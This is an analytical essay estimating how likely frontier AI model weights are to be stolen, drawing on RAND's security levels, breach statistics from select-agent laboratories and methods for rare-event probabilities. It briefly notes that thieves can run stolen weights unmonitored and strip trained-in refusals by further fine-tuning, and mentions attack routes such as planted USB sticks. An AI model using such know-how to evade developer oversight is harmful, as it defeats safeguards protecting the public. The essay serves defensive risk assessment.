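# Breach rates in high-containment laboratories, nuclear facilities and classified systems as a guide to the security of AI model weights

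## Model weights, breaches and base rates

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run or alter the model. Many of the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, keep their weights private and spend heavily on guarding them. How likely this security is to fail is hard to judge from the AI industry's own record, which covers only a few years and may leave out thefts that nobody noticed. High-containment laboratories (which work with dangerous pathogens), nuclear facilities and intelligence agencies have guarded dangerous or secret things for much longer. An analyst can count how often they have failed and then adjust for how weights differ from what they guard.

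### What the weights are and where they sit

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that when the network gets an example wrong during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Training repeats this process over billions or trillions of examples, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

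Training produces a very large file of numbers. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND put the frontier models of that time in the range of terabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The size still helps the defender somewhat, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to spot or block than one of a few documents.

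Training a model costs far more than running it. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while RAND estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Besides computing power, a thief needs the model's architecture, the structure of the network before training, and might be able to infer that from the weights. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said in an interview (*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris 2024) that the developer can't monitor a stolen model because the thief runs it on other machines, and that a little further training can remove any refusals the developer trained in.

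RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect the weights:

- the training run
- research on the trained model, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples)
- the company's own internal use
- public use through an API, an interface through which customers send inputs and receive outputs without touching the weights
- on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model itself

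The public service has to be online almost all the time, so the company cannot keep its only copy of the weights offline. There may also be stray copies, and a thief needs just one and will presumably go for the worst-protected. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected developers to move increasingly to keeping them only in data centres.

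Nobody can recall a copy of a model's weights once other people have it. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, made this point about weights that developers publish. A hosting site can take the file down, but people who have already downloaded it can keep sharing it, for instance over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. The same is true of a stolen copy. NTIA thought legal measures such as takedown requests would work better for larger models, because their users are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. Such measures would do little to stop a state that has its own data centres.

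Stolen weights become outdated as newer models overtake them. When Rodriguez raised this, Nevo answered that how much it matters depends on the worry. It is relevant to economic competition between countries, although a theft might still be worth years of progress. If the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, the arrival of a better model a few months later does not reduce that risk.

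### Security levels and the attackers they answer to

The usual terms for how well a developer protects its weights also come from RAND, which interviewed 32 experts, including AI company staff, security specialists and government personnel. RAND sorts attackers' operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection that would probably stop operations in the class with the same number.

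| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers looking for easy openings | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with significant access |
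| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

RAND describes SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, writing only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations in its class. In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would likely require help from national security agencies.

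Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reused the attacker classes in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applying them to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They point out that a stolen weight file gives the thief a working capability at once, whereas a stolen technique is of little use without chips, data and engineers. The budgets in the table may become outdated sooner than the classes. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to strengthen attackers who have few resources. If so, $1,000 will buy a more dangerous operation than it did in 2024.

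The scale doesn't give a probability of breach, because "likely" has no number attached and describes how a defence fares against a kind of operation without specifying a period of time. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. Those operations are spread over all their targets, but a system that stops most such attempts may well be breached by one of them over several years.

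SL3 also puts insiders and outside criminals in one class. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. A count of breaches has to separate them, because insider risk grows with the number of trusted staff, while outside risk grows with the number and skill of attackers.

Expert judgement does not fill the gap either. RAND's interviewees rated how feasible 38 routes of attack would be for each class of attacker. They largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Given this disagreement, even a rough count of breaches in other fields is useful.

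### Why look at laboratories, nuclear plants and secret agencies

The AI industry itself, the obvious place to count breaches, has too few known cases to give a useful base rate. In 2024 RAND identified one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. One or two leaks in a few years are about as consistent with a fairly low rate of theft as with a fairly high one.

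The count is probably also too low. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Others can take a long time to come out. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, intruders thought to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in the company's software updates. Some 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the intruders singled out more than 200 of them, including the Pentagon and Microsoft. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the intruders had about 14 months of undetected access. If organisations like these can miss an intruder for over a year, an AI company that knows of no theft may have missed one.

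Laboratories, nuclear plants and secret agencies have used vetted staff, guards, inventories and inspections for decades, and their failures have had longer to come to light. AI companies may have to become more like them. The SL5 benchmark requires protection equivalent to the US government's requirements for Top Secret and compartmented intelligence, and a separate RAND study of how to get AI developers to adopt security standards used the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors as case studies.

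People usually make this comparison as a warning. RAND listed American intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme and US nuclear power plants among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, an online essay, argues that most attempts to secure systems of such complexity have failed, and cites the Manhattan Project. These examples show that strong security can fail, but not how often, because a list of failures leaves out the sites and years without a breach.

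### Base rates, reference classes and priors

Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation that shows why a frequency would be useful. Suppose the head of an AI company gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% confident that each one won't leak them. If the employees decide independently, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 64%.

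The arithmetic is correct, but the 98% is an assumption with no time period attached. At 99.9%, the chance of a leak drops to about 5%, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumed figure. The record of how often trusted people elsewhere have betrayed their employers could help estimate it.

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable cases, per unit of exposure (the amount of opportunity for it to happen). Suppose a woman moves to a new street and wonders whether someone will steal the bicycle she locks up outside. Her neighbours kept 200 bicycles there throughout last year, and thieves took six. The base rate is six thefts per 200 bicycle-years, or 3% a year. The bicycles on her street are the reference class, the set of comparable cases used to calculate the rate. The 3% is her prior, the probability she assigns before she considers anything specific to her own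 case, such as an unusually good lock.

A woman estimating the chance that her expensive bicycle will be stolen could use the theft rate for the whole city or only for expensive bicycles on her street. The city has more thefts to count, but most of it may be nothing like her street. The expensive bicycles on her street are more like hers, but if there are only ten, one theft more or less changes the rate by ten percentage points. This trade-off is worse for model weights, because no laboratory or nuclear plant resembles an AI company as closely as one bicycle resembles another. Thefts of weights are also harder to count, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the company may not notice.

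### Three grades of breach and three causes

"Breach" can refer to anything from an unlocked door to stolen plutonium, so a breach rate means little unless the reader knows which events it includes.

A lapse is a failure of a rule or barrier in which the protected thing stays in authorised hands, as when a laboratory worker leaves a freezer unlocked overnight but no vials go missing. A loss of control means that the thing has got past its barrier or nobody can account for it, whether or not an unauthorised party has it. For example, a laboratory may count its vials and find one missing, which could have been stolen or thrown out with the waste. A compromise means that an unauthorised party has obtained the thing or a copy of it, as when a foreign spy photographs a secret file.

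The grades apply fairly easily to model weights. Under the SL2 benchmark, weights are stored only on servers, so at a company with that rule, a copy on a researcher's laptop is a lapse. If the researcher leaves the laptop on a train, the company has lost control of the weights. If a stranger finds the laptop and copies the file, the weights have been compromised. Lapses are probably far more common than compromises, so treating the rate of lapses as the rate of theft would overestimate theft, perhaps enormously.

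A breach's cause is separate from its grade. A breach has an accidental cause if nobody intended it, as when an official emails a classified document to the wrong address. That accident is also a compromise if the recipient had no right to see the document. A breach has an insider cause if someone with authorised access caused it on purpose, as when an engineer sells drawings from the plant where he works. It has an external cause if someone without authorised access caused it on purpose, as with SolarWinds.

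Some cases are hard to classify as external or insider. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that attackers drop USB sticks in an organisation's car park and wait for an employee to plug one in, and that this had happened several times at American nuclear sites. The cause is external because the employee meant no harm. If an employee takes a bribe to copy a file, the cause is an insider, even though an outsider paid, because the employee acted on purpose.

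The quantity to estimate is the probability that a frontier model's weights are compromised at least once, from any of the three causes, over a stated number of years. We use "at least once" because stolen weights can't be recalled, and the first stolen copy may do most of the harm. Deliberate publication by the developer does not count as a compromise. Neither does distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on the outputs of the old one. RAND includes distillation among its routes of attack, but the rival ends up with different weights. Any estimate has to state how many developers and years it covers, since 5% for one company over one year implies a much higher risk than 5% for the whole industry over ten.

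## Choosing what to count and turning counts into probabilities

Before opening the records, an analyst has to decide which grade of breach to count, what unit to measure exposure in and which years to cover. Any of these choices can change the breach rate tenfold, and an analyst who makes them after seeing the incidents can get almost any rate she likes.

### Grade, unit and period

Compromises are the obvious events to count, but they are rare and may go unnoticed. Lapses give a steadier rate, but it is useful only if the share of lapses that end in a compromise is also known. Losses of control fall in between, and counting them is most useful for physical items that an inventory can show to be missing.

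Applying a rate to the field it came from can reveal a mismatch. Suppose 200 sites report 400 lapses in ten years. If each lapse were a theft, the sites would have had 400 thefts. If only four are known, either lapses are a poor stand-in for thefts or 99% of thefts went unnoticed, and the second claim would need its own evidence.

The unit of exposure should be whatever the number of breaches grows with, which depends on the cause.

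| Unit | When it fits | Sign of a wrong match |
|---|---|---|
| Facility-year | Outsiders choose a site and attack it | Large sites have many more breaches than small ones |
| Person-year of access | Staff cause the breach, on purpose or by mistake | Breaches don't rise with the number of staff |
| Shipment | The danger comes mainly while the thing is moving | Most breaches happen in storage |
| Item-year in storage | Items go missing one at a time | One incident accounts for most of the missing items |

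An analyst can test a unit of exposure by comparing sites of different sizes. If sites with 500 staff have about ten times as many insider thefts as sites with 50, she should use person-years, because a single rate per site would be too low for the large sites and too high for the small ones. A rate per stored item may be hard to calculate for model weights, because the item would be a copy of the weight file and a company may not know how many copies it has. Whatever the unit, she should count incidents, not the items stolen. A spy who copies 10,000 documents in one evening has committed one theft, and counting it as 10,000 would make the record seem to contain far more evidence than it does.

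A long period includes more events, which matters a great deal when there are only a handful, but it also includes years when the guards, the attackers and the reporting rules were different. If recorded lapses triple in the year that a regulator makes reporting compulsory, the new rule is probably the cause. Counts for the most recent years are too low until someone discovers the thefts that occurred in them. The analyst should also avoid starting the count at a famous theft, since that guarantees at least one event and leaves out the quiet years before it.

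### Sorting mixed causes

Many breaches involve both an insider and an outsider. To avoid counting them twice, the analyst can apply these tests in order and stop at the first that fits:

1. If anyone with authorised access knowingly helped to bring about the breach, the cause is an insider.
2. If anyone without authorised access brought it about on purpose, the cause is external.
3. If nobody intended it, the cause is accidental.

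An employee recruited by a foreign service therefore counts as an insider, even if the service planned the whole operation. So do an employee who acts under blackmail and a spy hired under a false name, since both have authorised access and know what they are doing. If a hacker uses a password that a careless employee left on a public website, the cause is external, because the employee didn't knowingly help anyone. The cause is also external if a former employee logs in with an account that the company forgot to close, because the authorisation ended with the job.

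The insider test comes first because a foreign service has more people to recruit where more staff have access. As a result, the insider count does not show how often a state was behind the theft. A second column in the register, naming any other party involved, would let another analyst sort the cases differently.

The cause may change as an incident gets worse. Suppose an employee takes a secret file home to finish some work, and a hacker then steals it from his home computer. The employee broke the rules on purpose, so the lapse has an insider cause, but he did not knowingly help the hacker, so the compromise has an external cause. The analyst should apply the tests to the grade of incident she is counting. Cases with no known cause need their own category, because dropping them would lower the total rate.

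### From a count to a probability

Imagine a register of 200 facilities that all reported for ten years, which makes 2,000 facility-years. They had four thefts. The hazard rate, written λ, is the expected number of events per unit of exposure:

λ = events / exposure = 4 / 2,000 = 0.002 per facility-year

To turn this into the chance of at least one theft in T years, divide the T years into a large number n of short slices. The chance of a theft in any one slice is about λT/n. If the slices are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without a theft is (1 − λT/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λT), where exp is the exponential function. So

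chance of at least one event = 1 − exp(−λT)

For one facility over five years, λT is 0.01 and the chance of at least one theft is about 1%. Ten facilities over five years have 50 facility-years of exposure, so λT is 0.1 and the chance that at least one of them suffers a theft is about 9.5%. Adding ten risks of 1% would give 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts cases with two thefts twice. The calculation assumes that the facilities fail independently and that λ is known. Neither assumption is safe for AI companies that face the same attackers.

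Four thefts are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval for the expected number of thefts is about 1.1 to 10.2, or 0.0005 to 0.005 per facility-year. For the ten facilities over five years, this gives a probability of at least one theft between about 3% and 23%.

The unit can matter just as much. Suppose each facility in the register has 50 people with access, which makes 100,000 person-years, and insiders committed two of the four thefts. The insider rate is then 0.001 per facility-year or 0.00002 per person-year. For a company where 500 people have access, the first rate gives a 0.5% chance of an insider theft over five years, and the second gives 4.9%. The per-person rate is better if insider thefts increase with the number of people with access.

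### When there have been no thefts

If the register contained no thefts, the formula would give a rate of zero, and nobody should believe that. A more useful result is the highest rate that the clean record leaves plausible. At a true rate λ, the chance of seeing no events over an exposure E is exp(−λE). Setting this to 5% gives λE = 3.0, so the upper 95% bound is

λ = 3 / E

This is the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because surgeons may read that an operation has had no serious complications and conclude that it has no risk. For more than about 30 patients, they put the maximum risk at three divided by the number of patients. In the invented register, the bound is 3 / 2,000, or 0.0015 a year. That is three-quarters of the rate estimated from four thefts, so even 2,000 facility-years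 without a theft can't rule out a substantial risk.

Using the upper bound as the estimate is cautious, but it can distort comparisons. Suppose two groups of sites each have 100 facility-years of records, one with no thefts and the other with one. The first gets a bound of 0.03 and the second an estimated rate of 0.01, so the group with no thefts looks three times as dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in this way, and adds that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. This can happen when breaches are split by cause. If a register shows no accidental, insider or external thefts in 2,000 facility-years, each cause gets a bound of 0.0015, and the three add up to 0.0045. But the bound on the total is only 0.0015, because the register has no thefts of any kind.

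The alternative is to start with a prior and update it. For a rate, the convenient choice is a gamma distribution, a family of curves over positive numbers with two settings, a and b. They behave roughly like a number of past events and an amount of past exposure, and the average rate is a/b. After k new events in an exposure of E, the updated curve is another gamma distribution:

a becomes a + k, b becomes b + E, and the average rate becomes (a + k) / (b + E)

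The table shows the average rate estimated from the register under three priors. The flat prior treats all rates as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice in statistics, leans more towards low rates. Both are meant to assume as little as possible. The informed prior represents an analyst who already expected a rate of about 0.002 and gives that belief as much weight as 500 facility-years of data.

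| Prior | a | b | After no thefts | After four thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0 | 0.00025 | 0.00225 |
| Informed | 1 | 500 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |

The choice of prior barely matters after four thefts, but after none, the two priors that supposedly assume little give estimates that differ by a factor of two. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that an analyst with no events to count should put what she knows into the prior, since "noninformative" priors can give conflicting results. It also recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", because upper bounds can backfire in later calculations.

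Laplace's rule of succession, a popular shortcut, has a similar problem. If an event has not happened in n trials, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next one. The lecture notes *Base rates and reference classes* (2021) point out that, before anyone had served as US president, the rule would have given George Washington a 50% chance of resigning. They suggest taking the prior from a broader class of cases instead.

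To get a probability from the updated curve, the analyst averages over all the rates it allows. If A and B are the updated values of a and b, the chance of at least one event in a new exposure X is 1 − (B / (B + X))^A. With the informed prior and four thefts, A is 5 and B is 2,500, so the chance of at least one theft across ten facilities over five years is 9.4%. That is almost the same as before, because 50 facility-years is small compared with 2,500. If X were closer to B, using only the average rate would overstate the chance by more.

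### No class is neutral

The analyst needs a basis for her informed prior and for treating all 200 facilities as one group. Suppose that 40 of them hold especially valuable material and had three of the four thefts. Their rate is three thefts in 400 facility-years, or 0.0075 a year. The other 160 had one theft in 1,600 facility-years, a rate of about 0.0006. A facility's estimated chance of theft over five years is 3.7% using the first group's rate, 0.3% using the second's and 1% using the rate for the whole register. The analyst can't determine from the register which group an AI company belongs with.

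Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek says it arises when we can classify an event in various ways and its probability changes with the classification. Many think the problem is fatal to frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek argues that versions of the main rival views have it too, including subjectivism, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. So an analyst who says that her 1% is only her personal confidence still has to decide which cases count as evidence, if she wants that confidence to follow the evidence.

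*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. Estimating the risk of weight theft at a few AI companies is much closer to the individual case, so more data helps less than one might hope.

Forecasters have a more practical reply: use several reference classes. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a superforecaster (one of the top scorers in forecasting tournaments), uses Kim Jong Un's chances of survival as an example. A forecaster could use the life expectancy of North Korean men (68) or the ages at which Kim's brother, father and grandfather died (46, 70 and 82). Dictators would be a better class. Dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme would be better still, but Kim is the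 only member of that class. The essay argues that every class depends on some model of how the world works, so a forecaster should consult several models.

*Base rates and reference classes* uses several reference classes to estimate the chance, as of November 2021, that Joe Biden would still be president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run to the end, or 84%. Excluding terms that ended before day 288, the point Biden had reached, gave 92%. Death rates for men of his age gave 85%. Splitting the risk by cause and adjusting for Biden's wealth gave 85.5%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the split left very few cases for some causes. Four presidents had been assassinated, only one of them after day 288 of a term, so the risk was 7% or 1.7% depending on the class, and the 3.5% used in the notes was a judgement. Splitting thefts of model weights by cause will have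 the same problem.

There is some evidence that training forecasters to use reference classes, and to average when they have several estimates, improves accuracy. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* found this in one of five university groups that competed over two years. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%, as measured by the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. Those gains came from a whole package of advice, though, and tournaments use many questions whose answers soon become clear, so the results are weaker evidence about a rare event that may stay secret.

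Averaging also doesn't remove the need for judgement. The plain average of the two rates in the split register is about 0.004, while their geometric mean, which treats being too high or too low by the same factor as equally bad, is about 0.002. Two classes that share most of their cases shouldn't count as independent estimates. A forecaster can also define a class to suit her conclusion. The lecture notes cite an article from the 2016 US election that put Donald Trump in a class of candidates who "could never be president", found that none had ever won and gave him a 3% chance. The notes recommend simple classes, or an average over many ways of defining them. For model weights, it seems best to choose the classes before counting and to publish the rate from each, since a wide spread is useful information.

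### When the rate doesn't stay constant

The formula 1 − exp(−λT) assumes that next year will be like the years in the register. Thieves and guards both respond to events, so this may well be false. A publicised theft may lead every site to tighten its security, or show other thieves how to carry out their own. A model may also become a more attractive target as it becomes more capable.

If the rate varies from year to year, the analyst replaces λT with the sum of the yearly rates. Suppose a facility's rate starts at 0.002 and doubles each year. Over five years the rates add up to 0.062, so the facility's chance of theft is 6%, compared with 1% at a constant rate. For ten such facilities, the chance of at least one theft is 46%, compared with 9.5% at a constant rate. If the rate halves each year instead, the chances are about 0.4% for one facility and 3.8% for ten.

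Such a trend would probably not show up in the register, because even at a constant rate, all four thefts would fall in the same half of the decade one time in eight. The analyst has to look for causes instead. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, a forecaster named Chris describes setting a baseline from past data, then asking why it might be wrong and what could shift it. For theft, it helps to write the rate as the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. A site that nobody has tried to rob may have a perfect record despite poor locks. If attempts become ten times as frequent and the defences stay the same, the rate of theft rises tenfold.

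A more elaborate model may not help much. The discussion under *Multitudinous outside views* describes people who forecast COVID deaths by running an epidemic model a hundred times with slightly different settings. They trusted the narrow range of results, but then schools reopened or treatments improved, which the model had left out. An analyst with only four thefts as data would do better to work through a few simple cases, such as the theft rate staying constant, doubling or halving, and show how much the answers differ.

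## Counting failures in high-containment laboratories

American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must report every theft, loss and escape to the federal government. The government publishes yearly totals and, for recent years, the number of laboratories it regulates, so an analyst can calculate the rate of reported failures per laboratory for those years. From 2003 to 2024, leaving out 2016, the totals include more than 3,000 reports of escapes or possible escapes and no confirmed theft.

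### Biosafety levels and the select-agent rules

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff work on open benches with microbes that rarely make a healthy adult ill. Level 2 is for microbes that cause disease but that workers are unlikely to catch through the air. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease if inhaled, so staff handle them inside ventilated cabinets. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, which have few or no vaccines or treatments, and staff usually wear sealed suits with their own air supply. The levels describe protection against infection, so a higher level doesn't guarantee better protection against theft.

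The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the US health and agriculture departments, regulates a list of pathogens and toxins that includes anthrax, smallpox, foot-and-mouth virus and ricin. An institution that wants to hold any of these "select agents" must register, name everyone who will have access and pass an inspection. The FBI checks each person's records every three years, though a would-be thief with a clean record would presumably pass. In 2024 these checks barred 18 people, most of them for being in the country unlawfully or for a serious conviction.

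The Federal Select Agent Program defines the three events that laboratories must report:

- a theft is the unlawful taking of an agent
- a loss is a failure to account for an agent
- a release is an event that exposes a worker to an agent, or lets the agent out past the primary barriers, such as safety cabinets and sealed containers

A theft counts as a compromise. A missing agent counts as a loss of control until somebody explains the loss, and most losses turn out to be record-keeping lapses. A release also counts as a loss of control, but usually a mild one, because the term includes incidents in which the agent never leaves the building.

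### The figures for 2024

At the end of 2024, 230 entities, such as universities, companies and government laboratories, held registrations, and 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents. Of the entities, 181 had approval to work at level 3 and eight at level 4. Five of the eight were federal, two were academic and one was a private non-profit. During the year the program received no reports of theft, nine of losses and 273 of releases. None of the releases made anyone ill.

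Registered entities reported only 83 of the releases. The other 190 came from places such as hospital and diagnostic laboratories, which are exempt from registration. Their staff often handle a patient's sample before anyone knows that it contains a select agent. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Report to Congress on the Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases* (2019) lists 127 releases from unregistered laboratories in 2018, all of which involved staff handling the agent outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment. These laboratories weren't guarding anything they knew to be dangerous, so their releases are little guide to how often guarded sites fail.

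Dividing the 83 releases by 230 entities gives 0.36 releases per entity-year. At that rate, an average entity has more than an 80% chance of at least one release in five years. For theft, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/230, or 1.3% a year. The release rate was therefore about 28 times the upper bound on the theft rate.

The nine losses also look undramatic. One entity found its missing material after the program had reported the loss to the FBI. The other eight were record-keeping errors, such as staff using up or destroying a sample without updating the inventory.

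### Adding the earlier years

One year without a theft is weak evidence, so it helps to add as many years as possible. CDC (2017), released in response to a freedom-of-information request, contains the government's reports to Congress for 2003 to 2015, none of which records a confirmed theft. Federal Select Agent Program (2018) gives zero thefts for 2017. Judicial Watch, an American campaign group, obtained the later reports to Congress and quotes the totals for 2019. The agriculture and health departments' *Report to Congress* (USDA and HHS, 2021) covers 2020. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual reports cover 2021, 2022 and 2023.

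| Year | Registered entities | Thefts | Losses | Releases, including unregistered laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 291 | 0 | 12 | 201 |
| 2018 | 247 to 276 | 0 | 8 | 193 |
| 2019 | 247 | 0 | 13 | 219 |
| 2020 | 233 to 247 | 0 | 13 | 158 |
| 2021 | 233 | 0 | 8 | 177 |
| 2022 | 234 | 0 | 6 | 170 |
| 2023 | 226 | 0 | 8 | 215 |
| 2024 | 230 | 0 | 9 | 273 |

The number of entities fell in every year after 2015 except 2022 and 2024, so the counts in neighbouring years give the ranges for 2018 and 2020 and put 2017 between 247 and 276. At the low end of each range, 2015 and 2017–2024 total about 2,200 entity-years without a theft, which lowers the upper bound from 1.3% to about 0.14% a year. Including 2016, when there were 276 entities, would hardly change it.

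Including the years before 2015 would lower the bound further, but the reports to Congress omit the number of registered entities. If an average of 250 were registered, the bound for the whole period would be about 0.06%. That average is an assumption, so 0.14% is the safer figure.

These are upper bounds, and the best estimate is lower. 2,200 entity-years without a theft give an average rate of about 0.02% a year with the Jeffreys prior and about 0.05% with the flat prior.

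No 2025 figure is available yet. The program published its 2024 report in September 2025, and CDC's web page of annual reports, *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*, listed none for 2025 as of mid-2026.

The 230 entities in the pool vary widely, and an AI company may have more in common with the most heavily guarded ones. About half of the entities hold "Tier 1" agents, which the program considers the most dangerous if misused. The bound for a narrower group is higher only because it is based on fewer entity-years.

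| Group | Entity-years without a theft | Upper 95% bound on thefts per entity-year |
|---|---|---|
| All registered entities, 2024 only | 230 | 1.3% |
| All registered entities, 2015 and 2017–2024 | about 2,200 | 0.14% |
| Tier 1 entities, same nine years | about 1,100 | 0.27% |
| Level 4 entities, same nine years, assuming eight a year | about 70 | 4% |

So the record for level 4 laboratories alone is consistent with one theft every 25 years per laboratory. I doubt anyone believes the rate is that high, but the reason to doubt it has to come from evidence other than the level 4 count.

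The choice of unit matters at least as much. A registered entity has about 39 people with access on average. The program counted between 8,367 and 9,916 people with access in each of 2017, 2021, 2022 and 2024, which suggests at least 75,000 person-years over the same nine years. This gives an upper bound of about one theft per 25,000 person-years. For an organisation where 500 people have access, the per-person bound allows up to a 9.5% chance of at least one theft over five years, while the per-entity bound allows only up to 0.7%. The per-person bound is more relevant if insiders are the main worry, and it isn't very reassuring.

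### What the official counts leave out

The counts of losses and releases are harder to use than the count of thefts, because the government changed what it counted. Through 2013, the reports to Congress separated "confirmed" events from potential ones. A confirmed release generally meant that a person or an animal had fallen ill or tested positive. In 2013, laboratories reported 199 potential releases, of which two were confirmed. From 2014, the reports counted every event that met the legal definition of a release. That year's total was 168, of which three led to infections. The headline figures for releases, two in 2013 and 168 in 2014, are therefore not comparable.

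Reporting habits changed as well. The government received 83 reports of all kinds in the nearly four years to the end of 2006, then 71 in 2007 alone and 243 in 2009. Laboratories probably began to report events that they had previously kept to themselves or thought too minor, since they are unlikely to have become more than three times as careless in two years.

Losses went through the same change of definition. Between 2003 and 2013 the government confirmed only three:

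- In 2007 a package disappeared during shipment. The FBI believed that the courier had damaged it and thrown it away.
- In 2013 a laboratory could not find a vial of Guanarito virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever. The FBI found no criminal intent.
- Also in 2013, a patient sample that may have contained the bacterium behind tularaemia never reached the laboratory that was meant to test it.

Investigators explained away most of the others. In three early cases, laboratories could not account for infected mice, and investigators concluded that other mice had eaten them or that staff had sterilised them along with the bedding. That may well be right, but they inferred it from the fact that the mice were missing.

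Under the later definition, laboratories reported 87 losses in 2014, 2015 and 2018–2024, and the program recorded none as a theft. By the rule of three, at most about 3% of losses are thefts, provided that investigators would recognise a theft. If somebody did steal the missing Guanarito vial, the count would be one theft, and the upper bound would rise by a little over half. The result is therefore not very sensitive to a single misjudged case.

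A bigger problem is material that was never recorded in an inventory. From 2022 through 2024, the program reported 24 discoveries to the FBI of select agents that were outside registered space or not listed in the inventory, about as many as the 23 losses in the same years. If a thief had taken one of those vials before it was discovered, no inventory check would have shown a loss.

The count of failures also depends on what the program covers. Its 2024 report states that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since 2003. Malcolm Casadaban, an American researcher, died of plague in 2009 after working with a weakened strain, but his death isn't counted because the strain was exempt from the select-agent rules. An AI company could similarly report no thefts if it counted only thefts of its newest model.

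### How much is human error

*Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz, 2019) estimates how many laboratory incidents come from mistakes by staff. Its main source was the reports to Congress for 2009–2015, which contained 749 incidents at select-agent research facilities. Klotz attributed 594 of them (79.3%) to human error. A second set came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which requires reports of incidents with genetically engineered pathogens. Klotz attributed 86 of the 128 incidents in this set, which covered 2004 to 2017, to human error (67.2%).

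The share of select-agent releases attributed to human error depends on how one reads the official categories, which include needle sticks, spills, animal bites, work outside a cabinet and equipment failures. Failures of protective gear are hard to classify, since a glove may tear because of a careless movement or because it was badly made. For the 66 releases from registered entities in 2018, counting these failures as human error gives a share of about 80%, and leaving them out gives 47%. Human error seems to cause a large part of the releases, but "79.3%" is more precise than the categories allow.

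The categories also describe how the agent got out, but not whether anyone intended the release. If a worker deliberately cut a colleague's glove, the table would count the release as a failure of protective equipment. Almost all the releases were probably accidents, but the published totals can't establish this.

In some of the most serious cases, nobody knows the cause. The NIH reports included 11 relevant laboratory-acquired infections, and Klotz found that the facility had confirmed a human error in only three. In the other eight, neither the infected workers nor the facility knew how the infection had happened. The select-agent reports include similar cases from 2015, when annual blood tests showed that three workers had antibodies to a select agent and their laboratories could find no incident to explain it.

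Klotz used such figures to estimate the chance that a pathogen reaches the community through a worker who goes home unaware of being infected. For ten laboratories working for ten years on bird flu viruses that spread through the air between mammals, the estimate was about 20%, or a rate of about 0.0022 per laboratory-year. The NIH data suggested a figure five to ten times higher. That must refer to the rate, since a 20% chance can't rise tenfold. The chance over the same 100 laboratory-years would then be between about 67% and 89%.

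The estimate doesn't necessarily conflict with the program's statement that regulated laboratories have caused no reported illness among the public since 2003, because an infected worker can go home without infecting anyone else. The range shows how much an estimate can change when an analyst uses a different official set of incidents.

### Incidents outside the American register

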